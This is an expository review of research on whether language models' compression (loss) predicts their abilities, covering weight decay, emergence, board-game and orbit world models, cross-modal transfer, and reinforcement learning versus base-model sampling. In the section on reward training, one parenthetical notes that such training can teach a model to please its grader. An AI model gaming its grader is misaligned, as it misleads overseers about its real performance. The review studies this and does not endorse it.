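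In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) studied what happens when developers run out of new text. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on new text alone, on repeated text, or on a mixture of text and machine-written paraphrases of it. When they plotted average accuracy on five language tests against bits per byte on unseen text, all the runs fell on one curve. At the same bits per byte, models trained on repeated text did as well as models trained on new text.

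On harder tests such as GSM8K and HumanEval, models this small are close to guessing, so Qin and colleagues measured how many bits per byte a model needed to encode the correct answers. These results also fell on one curve, but this is less impressive because it only shows that one code length predicts another. Qin and colleagues conclude that validation loss predicts ability whatever the training setting, which seems too strong a claim to base on small models, averaged scores and a single source of text.

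Nobody in this debate claims that compression still tracks benchmark scores when the training data changes. Yuan and colleagues give the example of Seed-OSS, an open model whose developers released one version with synthetic instructions and answers in its pretraining data and one without. The two versions have almost identical information capacities, 0.17628 and 0.17633, yet the one with instructions does better on some benchmarks. Finzi and colleagues trained chess models on data that differed only in its order, and the models differed in what they had learned in a way that their losses didn't reflect.

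A more troubling exception comes from models trained on the same data. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied only the strength of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each training step. Many developers set it to 0.1. Han and colleagues trained several copies of a 1-billion-parameter model on 140 tokens per parameter. The copy trained at 0.1 reached a loss of 2.609, and copies trained at 0.3 and 1.0 did worse, at 2.621 and 2.706. But after fine-tuning on tasks that require written reasoning, the two copies with higher losses did noticeably better.

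Han and colleagues compared weight decay settings in five groups of models with up to 4 billion parameters. In four groups, the best setting for performance after fine-tuning was stronger than the best setting for pretraining loss, and in the fifth they were the same. Stronger weight decay seems to make a model's representations tidier and reduce overfitting, which may help the model learn something new. Each group had at most ten models, and the researchers warn that in very large models the benefit of a lower loss may outweigh this effect.

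Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared what models can do at a given loss, while Han and colleagues measured how well models learn from further training, so the two results don't quite contradict each other. Most people use models that have had further training, so Han and colleagues' comparison is often the relevant one for them. A developer who always picks the base model with the lowest loss may not end up with the most capable final model.

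### Sudden abilities and smooth losses

For most tasks, researchers cannot draw a smooth curve of score against loss and extend it to larger models, as should be possible if ability depended on loss in a simple way. Lourie and colleagues report that as few as 39% of tasks improve predictably, citing *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), an earlier paper led by Lourie. On the other tasks, scores may fall before they rise, show no trend, or stay flat and then jump. That earlier paper reanalyses results from two existing projects, so the share might differ elsewhere, and better measurement might raise it.

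Equal loss could still mean equal ability even if the curve is irregular. All models trained on the same data might fail a task until their loss reached, say, 2.2, and then begin to succeed. Du and colleagues (2024) proposed this kind of explanation for emergent abilities, which are missing in small models and present in larger ones. They argued that an ability appears when pretraining loss falls below a threshold for that task, whether through more parameters or more training. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) recounts some of Du and colleagues' evidence. Their models with 300 million to 3 billion parameters did no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K, while scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag rose smoothly over the same range.

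Other researchers, notably Schaeffer and colleagues in 2023, argued that much of the suddenness comes from how tests are scored. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and a grader accepts the answer only if all ten are right. The chance of a correct answer is then p¹⁰, while the code length of the answer is 10 × log₂(1/p) bits.

| Probability per token | Code length of the answer (bits) | Chance of a fully correct answer |
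| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.7 | 60% |

Going from 0.5 to 0.8 saves almost 7 bits but barely raises the test score, while going from 0.8 to 0.95 saves only 2.5 bits and takes the model from usually failing to usually succeeding. Someone who looked only at the test results would think the ability had appeared suddenly, although the model had been improving all along.

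Real tests show the same effect. Koh and colleagues tracked a 1-billion-parameter model through pretraining. Its accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems was so noisy that it seemed to fall slightly, but the code length of the solutions fell steadily.

Scoring can't be the whole explanation, though. Lourie and colleagues note that careful choice of metrics removes some of the irregularity but not all of it, and they cite Du and colleagues among the evidence. Even where scoring explains a jump, the jump may matter in practice. A program with one wrong line often doesn't run, so a model that gets nine lines in ten right may be of little use for writing programs, even though measuring compression can show that it is improving.

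### What an average hides

Most tokens have nothing to do with any particular skill, so a rare skill barely affects the average loss. Consider a skill that matters at one token in 100,000. Without it, a model gives the correct token a probability of 1/64, and with it, 1/2. That saves 5 bits each time the skill is needed, which is a large improvement. But the effect on the average is

$$\frac{5 \text{ bits}}{100{,}000 \text{ tokens}} = 0.00005 \text{ bits per token}$$

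Nobody would notice a gain this small. When Huang and colleagues drew several random samples of web text, a model's result typically varied by about 0.002 bits per character, or roughly 0.008 bits per token, which is about 170 times the gain. Comparing two models on identical text removes much of that variation, because a difficult sample is difficult for both. But other differences between the models can still hide the skill. If one token in 20 is a comma, a model that predicts each comma better by 0.001 bits makes the same gain, so it could have the same loss as a model with the rare skill.

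Training can still teach skills that are far too rare to show up in the reported loss, because they help compress the training text. If a skill helps predict one in 100,000 of V4.1-Flash's 45 trillion training tokens, it helps with 450 million tokens. Saving 5 bits on each would shorten the compressed text by about 280 megabytes.

This may also explain why models with equal loss have equal ability only when they are trained on the same data. Such models probably learn the patterns in the text in roughly the same order, since the common and easy ones save the most bits soonest. They would then have similar skills at a given loss. Training on different text changes the order, so models can reach the same average loss with different skills.

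The remedy is to measure the loss on text where the skill matters. In a file where one token in 100 depends on the skill, the same saving of 5 bits on each such token lowers the average by 0.05 bits per token, which is easy to detect. This is why Huang and colleagues got better predictions by matching the text to the test. Koh and colleagues apply the idea to individual tokens. They have a strong model write solutions to the test problems and measure how many bits a small model needs for each token. They give more weight to tokens that the strong model was confident about, on the theory that these tend to be the essential steps and that the rest is often formatting or style.

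With this weighting, code length measured on models with 1 billion parameters predicted the results of models 13 and 32 times as large better than six alternative measures did, averaged over six benchmarks. The predictions were typically within 1.5 percentage points of the actual results. Code length measured on very small models also identified the better of two training datasets about 81% of the time, using less than a hundredth of the computation that other measures needed for the same accuracy. So code length can help predict specific abilities, provided that someone already knows which ability to look for and has worked solutions to measure it on. Safety evaluations would need to test whether this works for hazardous abilities.

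### What a correlation can establish

Models that compress better usually have more parameters, more training and better data, all of which could also raise test scores. The correlation across 31 models might therefore reflect these common causes, in which case improving compression alone might not raise scores.

The scores that Huang and colleagues published allow a rough check on one such cause, model size. Among their seven models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, the correlation between compressing web pages and knowledge scores is still about −0.81, so size can't explain everything. Among the six largest models, it is only about −0.31. For the same six, the correlation is −0.59 in programming and, without Qwen, −0.88 in mathematics. These groups are tiny, and the knowledge scores of the largest models differ by only about 2 points, which is hardly more than noise. Still, the overall correlation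 seems to depend partly on comparing very small models with very large ones, and it is a poor guide to which of two leading models is better.

The effect of data quality is harder to separate out. CodeLlama-7B both compresses and writes Python well because its developers trained it on a lot of code. The experiments with fixed data rule out this explanation. When changes in size, architecture or training time all move models along the same curve, whatever lowers the loss seems to raise ability. However, the weight decay results show that this link can fail when models are fine-tuned, and the evidence for the link comes mostly from small models on common tests.

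Learning Python enables a model to write programs and also lowers the number of bits it needs for Python files, so a low loss is better understood as a sign of what the model has learned than as the cause of its abilities. Training to reduce the loss clearly does cause ability, since a base model can do a great deal that a network with random weights can't. It is uncertain how much of that ability comes from the compression objective and how much from the text. All 31 models in Huang and colleagues' study learned by predicting tokens, so comparing them can't show whether models trained on the same data with a different objective would have learned as much.

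## What a compressor learns about its data, and whether it carries over

Models with a lower loss can usually do more, but benchmark scores don't show how they do it. A model might predict its data well because it has recovered the process that produced them, or because it has picked up shortcuts that work only on similar data. A model that has recovered the process should cope when circumstances change, while one that relies on shortcuts is likely to fail. This difference matters for step 4 of the argument from compression to danger, the claim that ability reaches beyond the training data. Researchers have looked for it mostly in models of board games and simulated planets, because they know exactly what process produced those data.

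### Finding the board inside an Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of the squares played, not the board or the rules.

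On new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorization can't explain the low error rate. Li and colleagues retrained the model without any games that opened on one particular square, a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then used probes to look for the state of the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. Their best probes got the state of a square wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. They also altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. The model's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal on the altered board, which suggests that it was using this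 information.

Simpler, linear probes did badly at first, with errors above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Those roles swap every turn, so the signal for a black disc kept reversing.

Much of an Othello board can be predicted without understanding how discs change colour, since many discs still belong to whoever placed them. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares probes with a baseline that uses who last played on each square, and how long ago, but never flips a disc. The evidence that a network represents the board internally holds up best when discs are labelled by player rather than by colour. The finding isn't limited to one network, since Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting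 the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy.

The model still learns the rules imperfectly. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) added up the probability the model gives to all illegal moves, instead of checking only its top choice. The total rises during the game and reaches about 7% near the end.

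They also describe 2024 experiments by Keyon Vafa and others on a version trained on championship games. That model could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. One likely reason is that experts avoid bad moves, so their games give a model little evidence of whether an unplayed move is illegal or just bad. Li and colleagues' championship collection was also much smaller, with about 140,000 games.

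### A chess opponent that looks for mistakes

Chess models look much less reliable when an opponent tries to confuse them. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 models on chess games and had each play black against opponents that made only legal moves. One opponent always chose the move that led the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. Against a model trained on 10 million random games, this opponent forced an illegal move in 97% of attempts, compared with 67% for an opponent that moved at random. When the model also chose white's moves, with the researchers correcting any illegal ones, it made an illegal move as black in only 17% of attempts.

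So the same model can seem to have learned the rules fairly well or hardly at all, depending on who chooses the positions. Random training games aren't always better than expert ones. A model trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in only 11% of attempts against the random opponent.

Balogh and Jelasity also built an opponent that chose moves to make a board probe as inaccurate as possible. If the model relied on the board that the probe reads, this opponent should have led it to make many illegal moves. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, the opponent succeeded in 54% of attempts, less often than random play did. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models, the decoded board plays no causal role in predicting the next move. An accurate probe shows only that the information is present, so Li and colleagues' interventions are better evidence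 that their model uses the board than the accuracy of their probes is.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a good predictor can apply what it has learned to a related task. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error at all. In the simulation, Newton's law determines the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂ at distance r:

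$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict this force and then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure did recover Newton's law when applied to a learner that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

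They ran a similar test on Othello. They gave every board an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned models on a few examples. A model that represents the game as board positions should give the same answer for two sequences of moves that lead to the same board. The pretrained transformer scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, which was no better than the same network without pretraining (0.71). Pretraining did improve the scores of other types of network, but none scored above 0.7.

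When the models were asked to reconstruct the full board, they often made mistakes, but the legal moves on the wrong board were frequently the same as on the real one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models had recovered "enough of" the board to find the next legal moves. A compression objective would be expected to produce roughly this result. Knowing a disc's colour saves bits only if it changes the prediction of a later move, and a transformer can reread the whole list of moves each time instead of keeping an accurate board.

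In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure on orbits to how Vafa and colleagues turned positions into tokens, which was to divide each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The model started with no information about which bins were adjacent. Even after 20 billion tokens of training, it had learned only a rough map of space, and without accurate distances it could hardly work out a force that depends on distance.

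Liu and colleagues gave their own models plain coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions a model could see. For short time steps Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a_t\,(\Delta t)^2$$

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. A model that sees only the last two positions has to work out this acceleration, and linear probes could read the force from its activations almost exactly (R² of about 0.999). A model that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Kepler did before Newton. Its activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost exactly (0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9).

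The models with longer contexts also made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. So in this experiment, the better predictor had the less fundamental theory. Fitting an ellipse would work well for another planet but not for a spacecraft that fires its engine, and that weakness doesn't show up in the loss on ordinary orbits. Liu and colleagues' setup was simpler than Vafa and colleagues', since the sun's pull had the same strength in every example. They also relied on probes and didn't repeat the fine-tuning test, so it is unclear whether their "Newtonian" model would pass it.

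### True answers and predictable errors

Unlike data from games and planets, text comes from a process that includes people's mistakes. If true statements follow from a few consistent rules and false ones are haphazard, the true ones should take fewer bits to encode, and a compressor might come to assign them higher probability. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this idea, and its conclusions have since changed considerably.

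Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some training sets and all followed one consistent false rule in others. Researchers usually measure a preference for truth by checking whether a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than a single wrong solution. A model with 86 million parameters did so 87.4% of the time when the error was random.

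That measure is misleading when an error can take many forms. Suppose a model gives half its probability to the correct answer and splits the other half evenly among 12 wrong ones. Each wrong answer gets about 4%, so the correct one wins every comparison even though the model has no overall preference for truth. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct answer with all the wrong ones combined. The correct answer's share fell to 59.0%, where 50% would mean no preference. With a consistent false rule, the share was 48.8%, slightly below 50% mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter.

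A later experiment used larger models, with 474 million parameters, and varied how predictable the errors were. The correct answer's share is again its fraction of the total for correct and wrong answers.

| Errors in the training data | Share of the correct answer |
| --- | --- |
| none | 97.2% |
| random | 54.9% |
| one consistent false rule | 49.9% |
| a different error depending on one digit of the problem | 43.4% |

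In the last case, the correct answer was still more likely than the wrong answer that the rule produced, with 65% of their combined probability. Its overall probability fell below 50% only because the model also gave some probability to other wrong answers. The pattern was similar in models with up to 3 billion parameters.

These results fit the idea that models discount errors they can't predict, but they don't establish that compressibility is the reason. The first version of the study relied on an experiment that replaced one false rule with two. The correct answer's success rate in pairwise comparisons rose from 47% to 79%, but its share of the total probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. Krestnikov also tested false rules that required storing 1, 4, 16 or 64 constants. If models favored the truth because it takes fewer bits to describe, the correct answer's share should have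 risen as the false rule grew longer. At 86 million parameters, its share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that the preference depends on description length, and now treats compression only as the motivation for the work.

Frequency can easily outweigh any preference models have for correct solutions. When 60% of the solutions followed a consistent false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and when 80% did, they preferred it in 90%. A compressor trained on human writing should therefore learn common, systematic misconceptions along with facts.

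### A text model compresses pictures and speech

A model's abilities can also carry over to a completely different kind of data. The best-known example is Chinchilla, a text model that Delétang and colleagues used in 2023 to compress photographs and speech.

They cut the photographs into greyscale patches of 32 by 64 pixels, or 2,048 bytes each. They halved every brightness value so that it matched a text character, and stored the lost bit separately. A pixel of brightness 130, for example, became 65, the code for the letter A. Chinchilla received these characters as a string and predicted each one from those before it. They split the speech into pieces of roughly a tenth of a second.

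The paper's abstract gives compressed sizes of 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, but its main table gives 48.0% and 21.0%. The table also gives compressed sizes that include the size of the model, for one gigabyte of each kind of data.

| Compressor | Images | Speech | Images, with model | Speech, with model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,048% | 14,021% |
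| Chinchilla, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 24.9% | 262% | 225% |
| Transformer trained on Wikipedia, 3.2 million parameters | 215.8% | 228.2% | 216.5% | 228.9% |
| PNG for images, FLAC for speech | 58.5% | 30.3% | 58.5% | 30.3% |

The largest Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so it would have to compress about 1.3 terabytes of image patches before its advantage over PNG made up for its size. It is far too large to be a practical compressor. The raw figures, which exclude the model's size, are more informative about whether it has learned something that helps with images, because developers had already trained it to predict text and the help with images was a by-product.

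Delétang and colleagues attribute that help to in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the current input without any change to the weights. In support of this, compression improved rapidly as the model processed more of each 2,048-byte sequence. Knowledge of what things look like probably contributed little. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, and a model that uses this pattern can save many bits without recognizing a single object. Knowledge of English can't have helped much with speech either, because a tenth of a second is too short to contain most words. Chinchilla's training text may have included some encoded images or sounds, though Delétang and colleagues think this is unlikely.

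Minimizing code length doesn't by itself produce a general-purpose compressor. The small transformer in the table had the same objective but more than doubled the size of the files. It had learned the statistics of Wikipedia so thoroughly that it gave tiny probabilities to the pixels that came next, and it needed about 17 bits to encode each 8-bit value.

### When the transfer disappears

The small transformer might have failed because it was small or because it had seen only 100 megabytes of encyclopedia text. In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2024) kept the models small but greatly increased the data, training transformers with up to about 20 million parameters on 165 gigabytes of text, images or audio, or mixtures of these. The models read raw bytes, so a tokenizer designed for text couldn't interfere. The researchers tested each model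 on a gigabyte from sources it hadn't seen and included the model's size in the result.

These models did very well on the kinds of data they were trained on. The best one reduced audio to 49% of its original size, compared with 54% for FLAC. Models trained on all three kinds compressed each almost as well as models trained on that kind alone. But the models failed to beat standard compressors on a kind of data they had never seen, even after training on over a thousand times as much text as the Wikipedia model.

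Training on images or audio didn't improve text compression either. A model trained on 33 gigabytes of text alone compressed text better than one trained on 82.5 gigabytes of text and an equal amount of images or audio. A network of this size seems to have used some of its capacity on the other media without learning anything from them that helped with text.

Transfer is easier to find in somewhat larger models. The Pythia models are open language models trained on the same text dataset, and even the smallest, with 70 million parameters, can compress image patches and speech. Checkpoints saved during training show how this ability develops.

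| Pythia model and training steps | Text | Images | Speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 million parameters, 32,000 steps | 17.0% | 49.2% | 43.9% |
| 70 million parameters, 143,000 steps | 17.5% | 51.3% | 46.6% |
| 1.4 billion parameters, 32,000 steps | 12.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| 1.4 billion parameters, 143,000 steps | 11.5% | 43.6% | 38.5% |

With more training, the larger model got better at all three kinds of data, while the smaller one got slightly worse at all three. A small network may have to give up some general pattern-finding to fit more of the details of text, while a larger one has room for both. Unlike the figures from Heurtel-Depeiges and colleagues, these don't count the size of the model, so they don't show the size at which transfer begins.

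### Learning from automata before learning language

Training on data that contains no language can also transfer to language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on grids of coloured cells before training them on text. For each sequence, a different small neural network with random weights determined how the grid changed from one step to the next, so a model had to infer that sequence's rule from the earlier grids to predict the next one. The researchers used gzip to discard sequences that were too simple.

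This first stage used only 164 million tokens, less than 0.2% of the 98 billion tokens of text that the largest model (3 billion parameters) then trained on. Models trained first on automata reached the same loss on text 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as models that started from random weights. Their final perplexity was about 4–6% lower, and a 6% reduction corresponds to roughly 0.09 bits per token. The advantage didn't fade during training. Automata also worked better as a first stage than ten times as many tokens of educational web text.

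The effects on reasoning were less consistent. Lee and colleagues gave models with 1.6 billion parameters three tests, fine-tuning them first for two of the three. They counted a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeded.

| Test | Attempts | Text only | Automata first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 32 | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| BigBench-Lite, mixed reasoning | 4 | 25.9% | 36.5% |

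The difference on HumanEval, the programming test, wasn't statistically significant. The 1.3-point gain on GSM8K is small and the 10.6-point gain on BigBench-Lite is substantial, but both come from models that are weak by current standards.

To find out what had carried over, Lee and colleagues reset different parts of the network before it began to learn text. Resetting the attention layers, which determine what earlier information the model uses for each prediction, hurt performance the most. The automata-trained network had 22 times as many attention components that look for earlier occurrences of the current pattern as a network with random weights. Resetting the other main layers sometimes helped, presumably because they had stored details of the automata that were useless for text.

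Training on automata evidently taught the models to look for a rule in their context, which is useful for text too. Lee and colleagues suggest that automata are rich in epiplexity, or learnable structure. But a model trained only on automata can't produce English, and the gains appeared only after the models had also trained on billions of words.

### Video models and untrained tasks

Spillover is easier to see in models that generate video. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested Veo 3, a Google DeepMind model that produces short videos from a picture and a written instruction. To have it solve a maze, for example, they gave it a picture of the maze and asked for a video in which a red circle slides along the path to a green one. They examined 18,384 videos across 62 tasks that they judged by eye and 7 that they measured.

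Wiedemer and colleagues report that the video model Veo 3 can do visual tasks that nobody trained or adapted it for. Within ten attempts, it solved 78% of mazes on a 5-by-5 grid, while Veo 2, released only months earlier, solved 14%. Veo 3 could also outline the objects in a picture and find edges, though its edge-finding score of 0.77 was below the best specialized program's 0.90.

Whether the tasks were new to Veo 3 is less certain. Web video presumably includes people solving mazes and tracing outlines. The model also separated objects better when asked for a green background than for a white one (0.74 against 0.66), possibly because it had learned from the many videos that use green screens. Results also depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. For completing a symmetrical pattern, the best and worst instructions differed by 40 to 64 percentage points.

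A language model also rewrites the user's instructions before Veo receives them, and it may have solved some puzzles, such as Sudoku, itself. Wiedemer and colleagues checked that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't reliably solve the mazes or symmetry puzzles from the pictures alone, so Veo probably did most of the solving on those tasks. Video generators also typically learn to remove noise from video, an objective that is related to predicting data but differs from the next-token code length used for text.

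### Where spillover has and hasn't appeared

Ability has carried over most clearly when the old and new data require the same operation. Finding a rule in a sequence of grids is similar enough to finding one in a paragraph that practice at one helps with the other. It also seems to matter that the old and new data are similarly difficult. Lee and colleagues found that fairly simple automata were the best preparation for computer code, and more complex ones for web text, which is harder to compress than code. The network also needs enough capacity, since the smallest byte-level models gained little or nothing from training on other media.

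Spillover has been weaker when the new task depends on a part of the process that the original predictions didn't require. Vafa and colleagues' orbit model could achieve a low loss without learning about the force, so it had learned no concept of force to apply. Among their Othello models, those that tracked the board better also did better on new questions about it, such as which player had more discs. Accuracy at predicting moves was not a good guide to performance on these questions, because all the models already predicted moves well.

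In these experiments, the models mostly carried over skill at finding and continuing patterns. That skill can be very general, but it doesn't supply facts. A text model can discover from a few hundred pixels that neighbouring values are similar, but it can determine the melting point of a particular alloy only if its training data or context contains the number or enough information to work it out.

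## How much ability comes from later training rather than compression

Almost every widely used AI system has had both pretraining and post-training, so testing the finished system can't show which stage produced an ability. The more post-training creates new skills instead of drawing out existing ones, the less a base model's code length can predict what the finished system will do.

### What a reward changes

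Much of the dispute is about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set out the objective. The model π writes an answer y to a question x, and the checker gives a reward r of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Training maximizes the expected reward:

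$$J = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big]$$

Unlike the code-length formula, this one contains no text to predict. The model writes its own text, and only the result counts. (Such training can also teach a model to please its grader, but that is a question about goals rather than ability.)

A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and scores each by how far its reward lies from the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight is correct, it scores about +2.65 and the others about −0.38 each, and training makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. If all eight are wrong, they all score zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model then learns nothing from that question. The model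 must therefore occasionally succeed unaided before GRPO can reinforce the success, which is a good reason to expect GRPO to draw out ability rather than create it.

Training on a reward also doesn't penalize a model for getting worse at predicting how people write. Suppose people phrase the answer to some question in four equally common ways. The best code uses 2 bits to encode which phrasing a person chose. A model that uses one phrasing 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time gets the same reward, but encoding people's choices with its probabilities takes about 5 bits on average.

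Real models show this effect. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models with versions tuned on human preferences. The tuned versions were worse at predicting text from nine collections, including conversations with chat assistants, and further training on each collection didn't close the gap. They had instead become very good at predicting their own text. When continuing it, a tuned model gave its first choice of token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base model. Li and colleagues suspect this trade-off is fundamental, because a model needs a predictable future to plan coherently but has to preserve the real uncertainty to predict other people's text accurately.

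### Counting attempts

Researchers who want to know whether an ability was already present usually let the base model try many times. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p on each attempt, the chance is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems, and a base model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts but the second in 0.1%.

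| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 16 | 62% | 51% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

The model with later training solves four times as many test problems as the base model when each gets one attempt, but the base model solves more of the test when allowed repeated attempts.

With enough attempts, though, a model can reach a correct answer by luck. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would solve 23% of problems with 256 attempts at each and 64% with 1,024. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the problems that models rarely solved. The base model had produced at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and 5 of 6 on AIME, so luck can't explain most of its successes. Programming tests are harder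 to pass by accident, because the code has to run correctly on several inputs.

A high pass@k is useful in practice only if something can pick out the right answer. Someone who can't check proofs gains little from having 256 different ones.

### Evidence that the ability was already there

Yue and colleagues found the pattern in the table across several families of models. The trained models won on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The AIME problems that a trained model could solve were nearly a subset of those its base model could solve. (In programming and visual reasoning, the starting models had already been through instruction training, so only the mathematics results concern true base models.)

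By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions raised its score no matter how many attempts it was allowed. So some forms of post-training clearly add ability, and the disagreement is mainly about training on rewards.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked whether better sampling could replace later training. Their method favours whole answers that the base model would encode in few bits. It aims to produce each answer in proportion to p⁴, where p is the probability the base model gives that answer. Three answers with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 would come up 61%, 19% and 19% of the time. Listing all possible answers is impossible, so the program writes one, rewrites everything after a random point, and tends to keep the new version if the model gives it a higher probability. Repeating this takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling,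 but it needs no further training or checker.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Low-temperature sampling | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Karan and Du's method | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% |

On MATH500, low-temperature sampling, which favours likely tokens one at a time, improves a base model's score by two-thirds as much as reinforcement learning does. Ordinary sampling can therefore badly understate what a base model can do.

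The method works less well on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that it gave no consistent benefit on AIME, where reinforcement learning raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised the score to 18.4%. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, alone raised its score to 13.2%. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) links the effect of such openings to associations in the training text.

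Changing the opening word seems to elicit ability the model already had, since one word can't convey much mathematics. The 4% figure is harder to interpret because answers averaged about 6,200 tokens. The trained model therefore chose roughly 250 tokens in each, and some of those choices could reflect skill it gained in later training.

The success of fine-tuning on small datasets also suggests that the ability was present beforehand. In 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and others fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning and greatly improved its performance on competition mathematics. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026) discusses this kind of sample-efficient reasoning in connection with the idea that pretraining is the foundation of capability. A thousand examples seem too few to teach mathematics from the beginning, but the worked reasoning came from a stronger Google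 model, and the Qwen model had already been through instruction training.

Improvement from a small number of examples doesn't prove that training only elicited an existing ability. Cai and colleagues trained models in three rounds. In each round, they gave the models a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near or beyond the limit of what they could solve in 256 attempts, then applied reinforcement learning. These few dozen well-chosen solutions enabled the models to solve new problems. Pass@256 on mathematics tests rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5.

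### Evidence that rewards add something

Mingjie Liu and others reported in 2025 that prolonged reinforcement learning could expand the set of problems a model can solve. Later work supports a narrower version of that claim. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics and allowed 1,024 attempts per problem. After training, the share of problems solved at least once usually fell on mathematics tests, but it rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a reasoning task that the base model rarely solved.

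They also compared the strategies each model used when answering 240 questions 16 times each. The trained model used fewer strategies per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that didn't appear among the base model's answers. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search. With only 16 answers, though, a strategy that the base model uses 2% of the time has a 72% chance of not appearing.

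Even the rise on BoxNet doesn't settle whether later training gave the model new strategies. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that a model with a fixed set of strategies can solve more or fewer problems in 1,024 attempts because training changed how often it uses each one.

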